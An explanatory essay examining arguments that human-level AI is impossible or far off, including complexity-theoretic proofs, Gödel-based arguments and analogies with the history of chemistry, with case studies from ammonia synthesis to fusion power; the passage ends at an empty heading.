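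Van Rooij and colleagues draw much broader conclusions. They consider it astronomically unlikely that any AI built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind, and they call systems that seem human "decoys". They apply the same argument to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They argue that building a mind in parts would not help, because a tractable way to make and join the parts would be a tractable way to make the whole.

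### Guerzhoy's reply

Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof uses D in two senses. D first means the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast process can generate. The proof needs this wider meaning because Ingenia's method has to work on any samples that Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. The theorem does not exclude a method that learns human behaviour and fails on everything else, and such a method would satisfy a developer.

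Subset sum shows how much this matters. Suppose a shopkeeper's weights are 1, 3, 6, 12 and 25 grams, and she wants to make exactly 32. Each weight is heavier than all the smaller ones together, so she can start with the heaviest and use each weight that still fits. She takes 25, leaving 7. She skips 12, takes 6, skips 3 and takes 1, which gives 32. With a hundred weights like these, she would need only a hundred decisions. Subset sum is NP-hard in general, but the hard cases never occur in her shop.

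Human behaviour is also far from arbitrary. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and natural images have a layered structure. Learning systems can exploit such regularities if they have a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image, which makes them easy to train on photographs.

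Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. None of the mathematics changes, so the same reasoning would imply that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet a convolutional network did it in 2012. He also applies the proof to judging whether an image's average brightness is below the middle of the scale, which is plainly easy to learn. The theorem may be correct as a statement about arbitrary distributions, but it does not support the claim about human-level AI.

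Van Rooij and her co-authors give some weight to the fact that their distributions are not completely arbitrary, because a fast process must be able to generate them. If human thought is a fast computation, human behaviour belongs to this class. But the class also includes much that no person would ever do, and all the hard cases may be of that kind. Similarly, the shopkeeper's weights are an easy case even though they belong to the class of all possible lists of numbers, which includes hard ones.

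#### Could someone repair the proof?

A defender might argue that human behaviour includes hard cases because people can carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper, such as encrypting a message, and nobody can learn to predict the encrypted result without the key. Guerzhoy answers that this failure is uninteresting because it comes from hiding the key from the learner. If the data included the intermediate steps, or a program for the procedure, learning might be easy. Another person could not predict the encrypted message either, so failing to do so would not put an AI below human level.

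Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, gives a more modest version of the theorem, in which learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This version is easier to defend, but engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a network design. It is still unknown whether they can find assumptions good enough for human-level AI, and Guerzhoy accepts that they may never do so.

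The low bar in the theorem also makes the paper's broader conclusions hard to believe. The paper claims that existing systems fail to meet even this standard, yet a language model that gives a suitable answer to one question in ten does vastly better than a random string of letters. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns how the work grows as situations become more complex, but it suggests that ordinary conversation is not among the hard cases. The paper argues that an AI which seems human has not been tested rigorously enough. Better tests may well reveal differences from people, but they would not show that those differences are permanent.

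They have a better point about inevitability. Nobody has a method guaranteed to produce human-level AI, so nobody has proved that it is coming. Guerzhoy agrees. But most forecasters claim only that human-level AI is likely by some date, which doesn't require such a guarantee.

The journal that had published the theorem also published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. His *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) added an objection to arguments that rely on P ≠ NP. If no physical process can tractably produce human-level language, then either P = NP or the evolution of people was an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy thinks it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such an accident. This argument is weaker than his original reply because it is open to the objection from observer selection. Evolution also never learned from samples of human behaviour,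 so it did not have to solve Ingenia's problem.

#### Results about understanding the mind

Other work applies similar mathematics to the study of minds. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science Further Problems for Mechanism* (2025) describes a 2021 paper by Patricia Rich and colleagues, who imagine cognitive scientists with complete, error-free observations of behaviour. Even with such data, working out which mental processes produced the behaviour is intractable, and in some cases no algorithm can do it. In *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, Ozkirli (2025) argues that similar barriers may prevent neuroscientists from matching behaviour to measurements of the brain.

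These results give some support to the premise that people cannot understand minds, though here too a problem that is hard in general can have easy cases. The results matter most to anyone who plans to build an AI from a theory of the brain, and much less to a developer who trains a system to perform well.

### Are minds too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, go further in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that human intelligence is a complex system, like an ecosystem or the climate, whose many parts interact in so many ways that nobody can reliably predict how the whole will behave. Since no existing mathematics can model such systems in general, they conclude that people cannot model human intelligence and so cannot engineer it.

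The usual reply is that people often build complex systems that they cannot model or predict. *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the internet and the global economy as examples. But a human-level AI has to perform particular tasks well, and nobody built the economy to meet such a requirement. Training is a better answer to this part of the objection, because developers can measure performance on those tasks and adjust the system accordingly.

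A commenter on the post thinks this reply misses the point. He reads Landgrebe and Smith as claiming that a neural network only works if its training data resemble the cases it is later used on, and that human life has no fixed distribution to sample representatively, so no set of training data can be enough. This conflicts with the setting of van Rooij's theorem, where such a distribution exists, Ingenia can sample from it perfectly, and the difficulty lies in the computation.

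The objection is right that neural networks often fail on cases unlike those in their training data. It can't prove that human-level AI is impossible, though, because people also learn from limited experience and then face situations that nobody has met before. They cope imperfectly, and a human-level AI would only have to cope about as well. How far a given system can go beyond its training data has to be tested by experiment.

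The argument also assumes that human-level AI must reproduce human behaviour. A chess program can beat its opponent without predicting what a person would play, and a machine could do a job well in a way that no person would. If the obstacle is that present mathematics is inadequate, justifying the word "never" in the book's title requires a further argument that nobody will develop better mathematics or find a way to manage without it.

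### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which derive statements from axioms by mechanical rules. For any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, he showed how to construct a statement that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". Proving it would make the system inconsistent, so a consistent system cannot prove it, and the statement is therefore true.

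The philosopher J. R. Lucas (in 1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (in books published in 1989 and 1994) used this to argue that minds are not machines. A computer program that does mathematics works like a formal system, so it has a Gödel statement that it can't prove but that a human mathematician can see is true. Since this applies to any program, they concluded that no program can match the mathematician. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose allows that thinking may be some kind of computation, but not one that an ordinary computer can perform.

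The standard reply is that the mathematician can see only that the statement is true if the system is consistent. A machine can prove that conditional claim too. To know that the statement is true, the mathematician would have to know that the system is consistent, and this would be hard to know about a program complicated enough to match a human mind. People also hold inconsistent beliefs and make mistakes, so it is far from clear that they escape the limit. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, a machine might still do every paid job, because hardly any of them require judging the consistency of one's own reasoning.

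### What a proof would have to show about dates

Many arguments against human-level AI are about whether a particular method can work, not when human-level AI will arrive. For example, *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) argues that current neural networks cannot produce AGI at any scale because their structure is wrong. If that is right, developers need a different design, and the date depends on how long they take to find it, which could be five years or a hundred.

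A proof of intractability doesn't give a date either, because it shows how fast the computation grows with the size of the problem, not how much a given problem needs. A method that needs 2^(n/100) steps takes exponential time, yet it would solve a problem of size 1,000 in only 1,024 steps. To show that human-level AI is at least a certain number of years away, a proof would have to give the minimum computation needed for the tasks people actually do, and cover every way of building the system. Ingenia has only samples of human behaviour, whereas developers also reward models for solutions that a computer can check, including ones that no person has found.

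Suppose someone did prove that every method of building human-level AI needs at least 10^41 operations, the figure in Cotra's evolution anchor. If the computation used in the largest training runs grew fivefold each year, it would reach that figure in about 20 years, so human-level AI could not arrive before about 2045. A minimum of 10^60 operations would rule it out for about 48 years, and probably much longer, since such growth is unlikely to last. Either proof would only set an earliest possible date, because enough computation does not guarantee success.

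No one has proved that human-level AI is out of practical reach, and a proof would be very hard to produce for something as loosely defined as human work. Guerzhoy finds that many objections to language models, including LeCun's, rest on a more modest claim that may be easier to test, namely that models cannot learn the necessary abilities from a feasible amount of data. For instance, LeCun argues that language models lack a model of the world. A large enough neural network could probably contain one, so the dispute is over whether training on text would ever produce it. Researchers can investigate this by training systems on different kinds of data and measuring what they learn.

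## What does it mean to compare AI with chemistry before it became engineering?

The comparison refers to three stages in the history of chemistry. Alchemists could distil liquids, make strong acids and extract metals from ores, but they could not explain why a recipe worked or predict what a new one would do. Chemists then found principles, including the conservation of mass and a set of elements that no chemical reaction can turn into one another. They could now calculate how much a reaction should yield, and they knew that no reaction would make gold from lead. Chemical engineers later made production routine by dividing factory processes into standard steps, such as distillation and drying, which they could design in advance for a plant of any size.

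AI researchers have often said that their field is still at the stage of alchemy. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell agrees with Terry Winograd, who compared AI with medieval alchemy in 1977, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who did so four decades later. *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024) gives some reasons for the comparison. Researchers have no agreed theory of deep learning, and small details can disrupt their results. For example, some models became much worse after a software package changed its default way of rounding numbers. But the same work points out that sciences usually start like this, and that deep learning is only about 50 years old.

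Some researchers think the next stage has begun. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that parts of a theory are emerging, and that it will describe how networks learn much as mechanics describes how objects move. Even on this view the principles are incomplete, yet companies already sell AI to enormous numbers of people. Similarly, people made glass, soap and iron in quantity long before anyone understood the chemical reactions involved. Knowing which stage AI is in therefore isn't enough to predict how soon the next one will come.

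### From an analogy to a date

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, uses chemistry to argue that human-level AI is a long way off. In his 2018 essay *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, he writes that people have spent thousands of years trying to understand chemistry and turn it into engineering, and that human-level intelligence may be at least as hard. He suspects it will take hundreds of years. He also mentions gravitational waves, which Einstein predicted in 1916 and physicists first detected in 2015, and nuclear fusion, which has been "forty years away" for more than sixty years. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* classes this as an outside-view argument, which relies on similar cases and ignores the details of current AI.

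Arguments of this kind can be good ones. Suppose a builder says that a house will take eight months because the last one did. To judge the estimate, a customer would want to know three things:

- what the two houses have in common, such as their size;
- why that feature governs how long the work takes, as size does by adding hours of labour;
- which differences could change the answer, such as starting in winter.

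The philosopher Mary Hesse set a similar standard for scientific analogies in the 1960s. She required a causal link between the features two things share and the further feature inferred from them. A comparison with early chemistry can support a forecast about AI only if the features the two fields share affect how fast they progress.

Brooks's argument is weak on this point. AI and early chemistry may both lack principles, but that alone does not explain why chemistry took millennia. For most of that time few people worked on it, many of them in secret, and they had no accurate instruments. AI has many thousands of researchers who publish quickly and can run small experiments in hours. If progress depends on the amount of research, a century of alchemy might equal a very short period of AI research. Brooks could reply that a mind is much harder to understand than a chemical reaction, and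 he may be right, but his argument would then rest on the difficulty of minds, and the comparison with chemistry would add little.

His examples are also all problems that took a long time or remain unsolved. Physicists built a working nuclear reactor four years after fission was discovered, so someone who chose that example would get a much earlier date.

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks compares present AI with early aeroplanes, and human-level AI with reaching the Moon. He argues that better aeroplanes will change the world, but that nobody will reach the Moon without rockets, which work on different principles. He admits he "started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works", so the analogy explains his view well but gives no independent evidence for it. He also accepts that nobody knows how long human-level AI will take.

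Optimists can also draw comparisons with chemistry. Many people once believed that only living things could produce organic compounds, and textbooks often date the decline of that belief to 1828, when Friedrich Wöhler made urea in a laboratory. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this belief to the view that a machine could never be intelligent. A commenter on Brooks's post suggests that AI could advance as organic chemistry did, with each new part of a mind useful on its own. These comparisons make human-level AI seem more possible, but they don't show how quickly the parts will be developed.

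### Dreyfus and the wrong path

The best-known sceptical version of the comparison dates from the 1960s, when the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to assess the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Dreyfus concluded that they were on completely the wrong track (Brey, 2001), and they criticised his report vigorously.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) described a pattern of early success followed by stagnation in games, problem solving and translation. A fourth area, pattern recognition, had been difficult from the start. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but three years later a ten-year-old novice took only 35 moves to beat the program Simon had helped write. Researchers had built a mechanical dictionary by 1954, but another decade and about $16 million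 of government money had not produced good automatic translation.

Dreyfus thought AI researchers were wrong to believe that intelligent tasks lay on a continuum, so that success with easy tasks brought them closer to the hard ones. He wrote that, by this reasoning, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the Moon. Alchemists had made the same mistake. Their success in obtaining mercury from what looked like dirt encouraged them to spend centuries trying to turn lead into gold. Physicists eventually turned tiny amounts of lead into gold by altering the nuclei of atoms, which chemical reactions cannot do.

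Dreyfus supported the analogy by describing what the programs lacked. A good chess player notices that part of the board looks promising without checking every piece in turn, and then works through the possible moves. The programs could work through moves, but Dreyfus did not think a digital computer could notice promising areas in this way, because it handles information in separate, unambiguous pieces. He expected that major progress would need an entirely different kind of machine.

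Dreyfus also parodied two AI researchers who had written that no theorem showed an insurmountable obstacle to reaching human intelligence. He rewrote their passage as a fifteenth-century alchemist might have written it about the philosopher's stone, the substance that was supposed to make gold. The parody is fair, because the absence of a proof that a goal is impossible is no evidence that a method of reaching it is working.

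Dreyfus thought AI resembled alchemy because its success was followed by stagnation. If a field has stalled because its basic approach is wrong, more work on that approach will not help, so the resemblance could affect the speed of progress. But a field can also stall because its computers are too slow or it has too little data. In chess, more speed was largely enough. The machine that beat the world champion in 1997 examined about 200 million positions a second, using the kind of brute-force search that Dreyfus thought inadequate. Go and translation needed a change of method, from mainly hand-written rules to neural networks that learn patterns from examples. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, judged that such networks outperformed people in every one of Dreyfus's four areas except problem solving.

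Dreyfus was right that several areas of AI needed a different method, and good translation did take about fifty more years. He was wrong that they also needed a different machine, since neural networks run on digital computers. He could not have worked out from the comparison with alchemy which part of the approach had to change, and how long progress would take depended on which part it was.

A sceptic who uses his argument today has to show that current methods are stalling, or explain in advance why they will stall. Saying that climbing a tree also goes well until the top is not enough, because the same could be said of a method that was going to succeed.

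### Rahimi, LeCun and useful devices without a theory

The comparison returned in December 2017, when AI was doing very well. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said while accepting an award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading AI conference, that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He accepted that the methods worked, just as alchemy had produced useful results, but he complained that researchers relied on tricks they did not understand. He thought this was fine for photo-sharing services, but he wanted systems that affect health care and public debate to rest on reliable knowledge.

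One such trick is the choice of learning rate, which sets how much a network changes after each mistake. MindBlog (2018) quotes the computer scientist François Chollet, who says that researchers adopt favourite ways of tuning it without knowing why one is better than another. As remedies, Rahimi proposed removing the parts of a system one at a time to find out what each does, and checking whether an improvement on some cases makes others worse.

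Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that useful devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before the theory of flight. He thought this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only once they have practical importance. He also thought that demanding theory first does harm. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked well, partly because nobody could prove that training them would succeed.

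LeCun's examples show that people can make progress without a theory, but not that they are likely to, because he lists only devices that worked. Alchemists who tried to make gold and the many inventors who tried to build perpetual-motion machines also didn't understand what they were trying to make, and they failed.

Whether a lack of theory slows a field depends on how easily people can see that something has failed. Someone who grinds a bad lens finds out by looking through it, but a code can still seem secure to its designer after an enemy has broken it. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares cryptography before its modern theory with alchemy, and theory made a great difference to cryptography. AI resembles both cases. Developers can usually see whether a new model solves more problems than the last one, so they can improve its abilities by trial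 and error. They find it much harder to tell whether it will behave well in untested situations. Rahimi's complaint is therefore a better reason to expect delays in using AI for important work than to expect human-level ability to arrive late.

Theory could still affect that date by reducing costs. Trial and error is practical with small models, but developers can't afford to repeat their largest training runs many times. The more they depend on such runs, the more money they would save with a theory that predicted the results.

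The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever agree with Rahimi for another reason. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), they argue that the makers of AI have no theory that justifies treating its output as meaningful statements. Such a theory matters for deciding what a system's words mean and when to trust them, but a system could do a job as well as a person while philosophers still disagreed about the theory.

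LeCun now doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence. This is consistent with what he told Rahimi, because he thinks AI needs a better design, and people can invent a design before they have a theory of it.

### Jordan and a new branch of engineering

Michael Jordan, a computer scientist and statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, compared AI with the birth of chemical engineering in his essay *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* (2018). He thought a new discipline was forming from ideas such as information, algorithms, uncertainty and inference, as chemical engineering had formed from chemistry. People were already combining these ideas but had no settled principles for doing so, much as people built bridges before civil engineering existed.

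Jordan gave an example from his wife's pregnancy. An ultrasound showed white spots, which doctors took as a sign of Down syndrome, and they offered a further test that carried a small risk of killing the fetus. Jordan found that the statistics behind the diagnosis came from a study conducted ten years earlier with a lower-resolution machine, and he concluded that the spots were probably visual noise from the newer machine. Every component had worked, but nobody had designed the whole system to track where its data came from and whether it still applied.

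In 2018 Jordan thought AI was very far from imitating human intelligence in general, but he used the comparison with chemistry to argue about priorities, not to support that view. He pointed out that nobody set out to build chemical factories by first creating an artificial chemist, and he saw no more reason to build human-like AI first in order to get reliable medical or transport systems. Grosz (2019), in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article*, supports Jordan's demand for systems that "work as claimed".

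On this account, AI resembles early chemical engineering in having known components but no reliable rules for combining them. The lack of such rules plausibly determines how soon hospitals can depend on AI. It has much less bearing on when a laboratory will first build a system that can do what people do, which would count as human-level AI even if it were expensive and unreliable. Jordan's question about the artificial chemist also brings out a difference between the two fields. AI companies now use their models to develop better models, whereas a chemical plant cannot help to design the next one.

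### Are the principles already known?

The optimistic version of the comparison puts AI at a later stage, where the principles are known and only money and time are lacking. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came close to this view in early 2025. He wrote in January that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and in February that developers could apparently spend any amount of money on AI and get continuous, predictable gains. He based the second claim on the scaling laws that link loss to training computation. Fisher and Severini find similar confidence in an essay he published in 2021, and argue that people on both sides of the debate rely more on metaphors and views of history than on technical facts.

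Scaling laws resemble some early principles of chemistry. In 1662 Robert Boyle published the law that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. He could not explain this as later physicists did, but the law was precise and engineers still use it. Scaling laws are also measured regularities without an agreed explanation, but that does not make them useless for engineering.

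A law is useful for forecasting only if it predicts the thing people want. Boyle spent years trying to make gold, and his law could not be used to predict whether he would succeed. In the scaling law L = a × C^(−b), L is loss and C is training computation. If b is 0.05, as an illustration, halving the loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much computation. If training computation kept growing fivefold a year, developers would halve the loss in about nine years. To turn this forecast of loss into a date for human-level AI, they would also need to know what loss a model must reach before it can do people's work, and whether any loss on text would be low enough.

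Nobody has that second law. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) observes that Claude Shannon was already studying how to predict the next letter in a text in 1948, yet no theory up to 2020 had predicted that training a machine on this kind of task would produce reasoning and conversation. It argues that practice may stay ahead of theory permanently in systems of this kind. If so, sceptics cannot assume that human-level AI has to wait for a theory. But the scaling laws alone don't justify Altman's confidence either, because so far nobody has been able to predict the abilities that matter most.

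## How long did other technologies take to pass from science to engineering?

Other technologies have taken anywhere from a few years to many centuries to pass from science to engineering. The table gives separate dates for the principle, the first working device and routine use.

| Case | Main principle known | First working device | Routine use | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Air pressure, 1640s; theory of heat engines, 1824 | 1712 | Pumping mines, by the 1730s | Crude metalworking and heavy use of fuel |
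| Synthetic dyes | Structure of benzene, 1865 | 1856 | From 1857 | Very little for the first dye; planned dyes had to wait for the theory |
| Ammonia from air | Theory of chemical equilibrium, 1880s | 1909 | 1913 | Finding a cheap catalyst and a reactor that could stand the pressure |
| Nuclear fission | 1939 | Reactor 1942, bomb 1945 | Electricity for a grid, 1954 | Producing enough uranium-235 and plutonium |
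| Fusion power | 1920s and 1930s | No device has yet made more electricity than it uses | None | Unstable fuel, damage to materials, slow and costly experiments |
| Turning one element into another | Structure of the atom, 1911 to 1919 | 1919 | Isotopes from reactors, 1946 | Chemical reactions cannot change a nucleus |

In several rows someone could defend a different date for the principle, and the choice changes the length of the wait.

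### Ammonia from the air

In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that natural nitrogen fertiliser was running out and that people would starve unless chemists learned to make it from air. Air is about 80% nitrogen, but a very strong bond holds the atoms together in pairs, and most plants can't use it in that form. The reaction chemists wanted combines nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃.

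It runs in both directions, and the mixture settles at an equilibrium, where the two directions balance. By the 1880s chemists could describe how this balance shifts. At a given temperature, the pressures of the three gases satisfy

p(NH₃)² ÷ [p(N₂) × p(H₂)³] = K,

where K is a constant. If someone doubles all three pressures, the top of the fraction grows fourfold and the bottom sixteenfold, so more gas has to turn into ammonia before the ratio returns to K. As long as ammonia is a small part of the mixture, its share rises in proportion to the pressure. K also falls as the temperature rises, so heating the gases speeds up the reaction but lowers the yield. At 500°C the mixture contains only about 0.1% ammonia at ordinary pressure, but nearly 18% at 200 times that pressure.

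Before anyone had measured K properly, even experts made mistakes. In 1900 Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading chemist, thought he had made ammonia with an iron catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. Carl Bosch, a young chemist at the German company BASF, found that the ammonia had come from nitrogen already in the iron. A year later Henry Le Chatelier, who had stated the rule about pressure, tried the reaction at high pressure, but his apparatus exploded and he gave up.

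Fritz Haber measured the equilibrium and then built a high-pressure apparatus that in 1909 produced about 125 millilitres of ammonia an hour, with osmium as the catalyst. Factories could not rely on osmium because the world's supply was only 80 kilograms, as Ertl recounts in *Reactions at Surfaces* (2007), his Nobel lecture. Alwin Mittasch of BASF had to find a substitute. According to the biographical entry *Mittasch, Alwin*, he assumed that the metal catalyst briefly forms a nitride, a compound with nitrogen, and drew on his earlier work with such compounds. His guess narrowed the search, but it still took thousands of tests before a material derived from a Swedish iron ore proved to be a good catalyst. Almost all ammonia plants still used that type of catalyst when Ertl gave his lecture.

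The reactor was as hard a problem as the catalyst. Hot hydrogen under pressure drew the carbon out of steel and made it crack, so Bosch eventually lined the reactors with soft iron. Nobody sold parts that could withstand these conditions, so BASF designed its own, and in 1912 it set up the chemical industry's first materials-testing facility. BASF's *1913 / First Ammonia Synthesis Plant* dates the start of the scale-up to 1908 and the opening of the plant in Oppau, Germany, to 1913.

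Chemists still didn't know how the catalyst worked. In 1974 Paul Emmett, a pioneer of catalysis research, said it was unresolved whether nitrogen reacts on the iron as whole molecules or as separate atoms. Gerhard Ertl then studied the reaction on clean, flat iron crystals. When he raised the hydrogen pressure, the number of nitrogen atoms on the surface fell sharply, which meant hydrogen was reacting with the atoms. He also found that only about one in a million nitrogen molecules striking the iron splits and sticks, which makes splitting the slowest step. Physics Today's *Nobel chemistry prize honors career in surface science* dates his diagram of the whole process to 1983, 70 years after the plant opened. Yields calculated from the mechanism closely matched those of real plants.

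BASF therefore needed the equilibrium theory but not an explanation of how the catalyst worked. Haber could use the theory to work out which pressures and temperatures made a useful yield possible. Knowing the mechanism might have shortened the search for a catalyst, but Mittasch could compare catalysts by measuring how much ammonia each produced. Someone who argues that AI must wait until researchers understand what happens inside a neural network is asking for the equivalent of Ertl's mechanism. A stronger sceptical argument is that AI has no equivalent of the equilibrium theory, since nobody can calculate which training conditions would produce human-level ability.

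### The birth of chemical engineering

When the Oppau plant opened, chemical engineering barely existed as a discipline. George Davis, an English consultant, had lectured on it in Manchester in 1887 and published a *Handbook of Chemical Engineering* in 1901. Earlier books had each covered one industry, such as brewing or dyeing. Davis arranged his by operations that many industries share, such as distillation and evaporation, according to the Science History Institute's *George E. Davis*. In 1915 the American consultant Arthur D. Little named these "unit operations" in a report to the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to the Institute's *Arthur D. Little, William H. Walker, and Warren K. Lewis*.

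Cohen (1996) argues in *The Early History of Chemical Engineering* that unit operations became a real method around 1910, once researchers had begun to measure how each piece of equipment performed. The usual account credits Davis with the idea and Little with the name, but Cohen argues that Davis only described equipment, much as a manufacturer's catalogue would. Colleges in London and Boston had taught courses called chemical engineering since the 1880s, but few students wanted them at first. In the five years to 1909, MIT awarded 65 degrees in chemical engineering and 82 in chemistry. Five years later the figures were 132 and 50.

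Heating a liquid shows what the measurements made possible. The heat that passes through a metal wall each second is

heat flow = U × A × ΔT,

where A is the area of the wall, ΔT is the difference in temperature across it and U is a number that engineers have to measure for each combination of materials. Suppose a factory needs to transfer 1,000 kilowatts across a difference of 50 degrees, and U is 1 kilowatt per square metre per degree. The wall must then have an area of 20 square metres. An engineer in Davis's day would have picked a heater from a catalogue and relied on experience.

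In 1923 three MIT teachers published a textbook with the data and mathematics for such calculations. Cohen writes that engineers could then predict the performance of equipment well enough to build fewer pilot plants, the expensive trial versions of a factory, or none at all. The method still relied partly on approximations based on measurements. Textbooks began to derive much of it from basic physics only in about 1960, though Cohen sees no theoretical reason why someone could not have written such a book in 1920.

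The new discipline made chemical plants cheaper and more predictable, but the chemical industry was much older. John Roebuck was making sulphuric acid in large lead-lined chambers in the 1740s, about 170 years before Little's report. The first human-level AI could likewise be built long before the field has settled design rules.

### Steam engines and dyes

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built an engine that pumped water out of a coal mine in the English Midlands. He filled a cylinder with steam and sprayed cold water into it. The steam condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and the pressure of the air outside pushed the piston down. The theory of such engines dates from 1824, when the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that their efficiency has an upper limit. In modern form, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

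1 − (T_cold ÷ T_hot),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and surroundings at 20°C, that is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. Newcomen's engines managed less than 1%. James Watt had cut their fuel use by well over half in the 1770s, without Carnot's theory, by condensing the steam in a separate vessel.

LeCun is right that the steam engine came before thermodynamics, but Newcomen's engine relied on earlier science. It used atmospheric pressure, which Evangelista Torricelli had demonstrated in the 1640s. The engine came nearly 70 years after Torricelli's demonstration and 112 years before Carnot's work on thermodynamics.

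The first widely sold synthetic dye was an accident. In 1856 William Perkin, an 18-year-old student in London, tried to make quinine, a malaria drug, by counting atoms. Two molecules of a compound made from coal tar, plus three atoms of oxygen, have exactly the atoms of one molecule of quinine and one of water:

2 C₁₀H₁₃N + 3 O → C₂₀H₂₄N₂O₂ + H₂O.

The equation balances, but it doesn't show how the atoms connect, and the experiment produced no quinine. Perkin then treated aniline, a simpler coal-tar compound, with potassium dichromate and unexpectedly got a purple dye, which he started making commercially the next year. Meile der Innovationen's *1869 Alizarin 1890 Indigo 1901 Indanthrene 1913 Ammonia synthesis* describes the discovery but misdates it to 1859.

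In 1865 August Kekulé proposed that benzene, the parent compound of aniline, contains a ring of six carbon atoms. Chemists could now plan a molecule, and within a few years two of them had made alizarin, the red dye in madder root. Quinine was much harder, and chemists first reported a full route to it in 1944, 88 years after Perkin's attempt. His work soon led to a product that people would buy, but not to the quinine he had set out to make. AI companies also have products that sell well, and a forecaster has to decide how far those count as progress towards human-level AI.

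### Fission and fusion

By 1939, physicists understood the basis of both nuclear fission, which splits heavy nuclei, and fusion, which joins light ones. A fission bomb was ready within seven years, but fusion has still not supplied electricity to a power grid.

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nuclei had split. Other physicists soon found that each split releases more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. This chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new splits that each split causes, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1.

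Enrico Fermi's team could estimate k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, by stacking uranium and graphite in piles too small to sustain a reaction. In 1941 one pile gave an estimate of about 0.87. The team tried purer materials and better arrangements until k passed 1, and in December 1942 they started the first reactor. The bomb took until July 1945, mainly because the United States had to build enormous factories to produce uranium-235 and plutonium. The programme cost about $2 billion then and employed more than 100,000 people.

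Physicists in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory fused nuclei in 1934, the year after he dismissed hopes of atomic power, and the first hydrogen bomb exploded in 1952. A fusion power station is harder to build than a bomb because it has to control the reaction and keep it going. According to Jacobs in *After 70 years of false starts, fusion energy is finally gaining momentum*, the main obstacles are keeping the fuel stable at more than 100 million degrees and making the surrounding walls survive intense heat and bombardment by neutrons.

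Only one machine, the National Ignition Facility in California, has released more energy from fusion than it put into the fuel, writes Shankland (2026) in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post for the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS). It did so in December 2022. *The Star that Never Rises*, by the blogger needsofthemany98, reports that the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15, but the facility drew 300 to 400 megajoules of electricity from the grid. The energy released was about one and a half times what reached the fuel, but only about 1% of the electricity used.

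The largest fusion project is ITER, an experimental reactor that 35 countries are building in France. In October 2026 the last of the nine steel sections of its reaction chamber arrived, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Construction began in 2010, and the managers planned the first test for 2018. They later moved it to 2025, and in 2024 they announced a new plan to start fusion experiments in 2035. ITER should produce 500 megawatts of heat from 50 megawatts of heating, but it may need another 300 megawatts of electricity to run. Even with generating equipment, which it will not have, ITER could turn its heat into only 200 megawatts of electricity at a typical efficiency of 40%.

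Private companies promise power sooner. CFS plans to switch on a test machine in 2027 and connect a power plant to the grid in the early 2030s. Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura* (2026) quotes its co-founder Brandon Sorbom, who has an obvious interest in the claim, as saying that fusion is "becoming an industrial effort, not simply a scientific one". ITER's chief scientist says no fusion plant will supply the grid within the next five to ten years, according to Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times article. In November 2026 the French government called fusion power achievable "this century", according to Révolution Énergétique's *Fusion nucléaire*.

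### Turning one element into another

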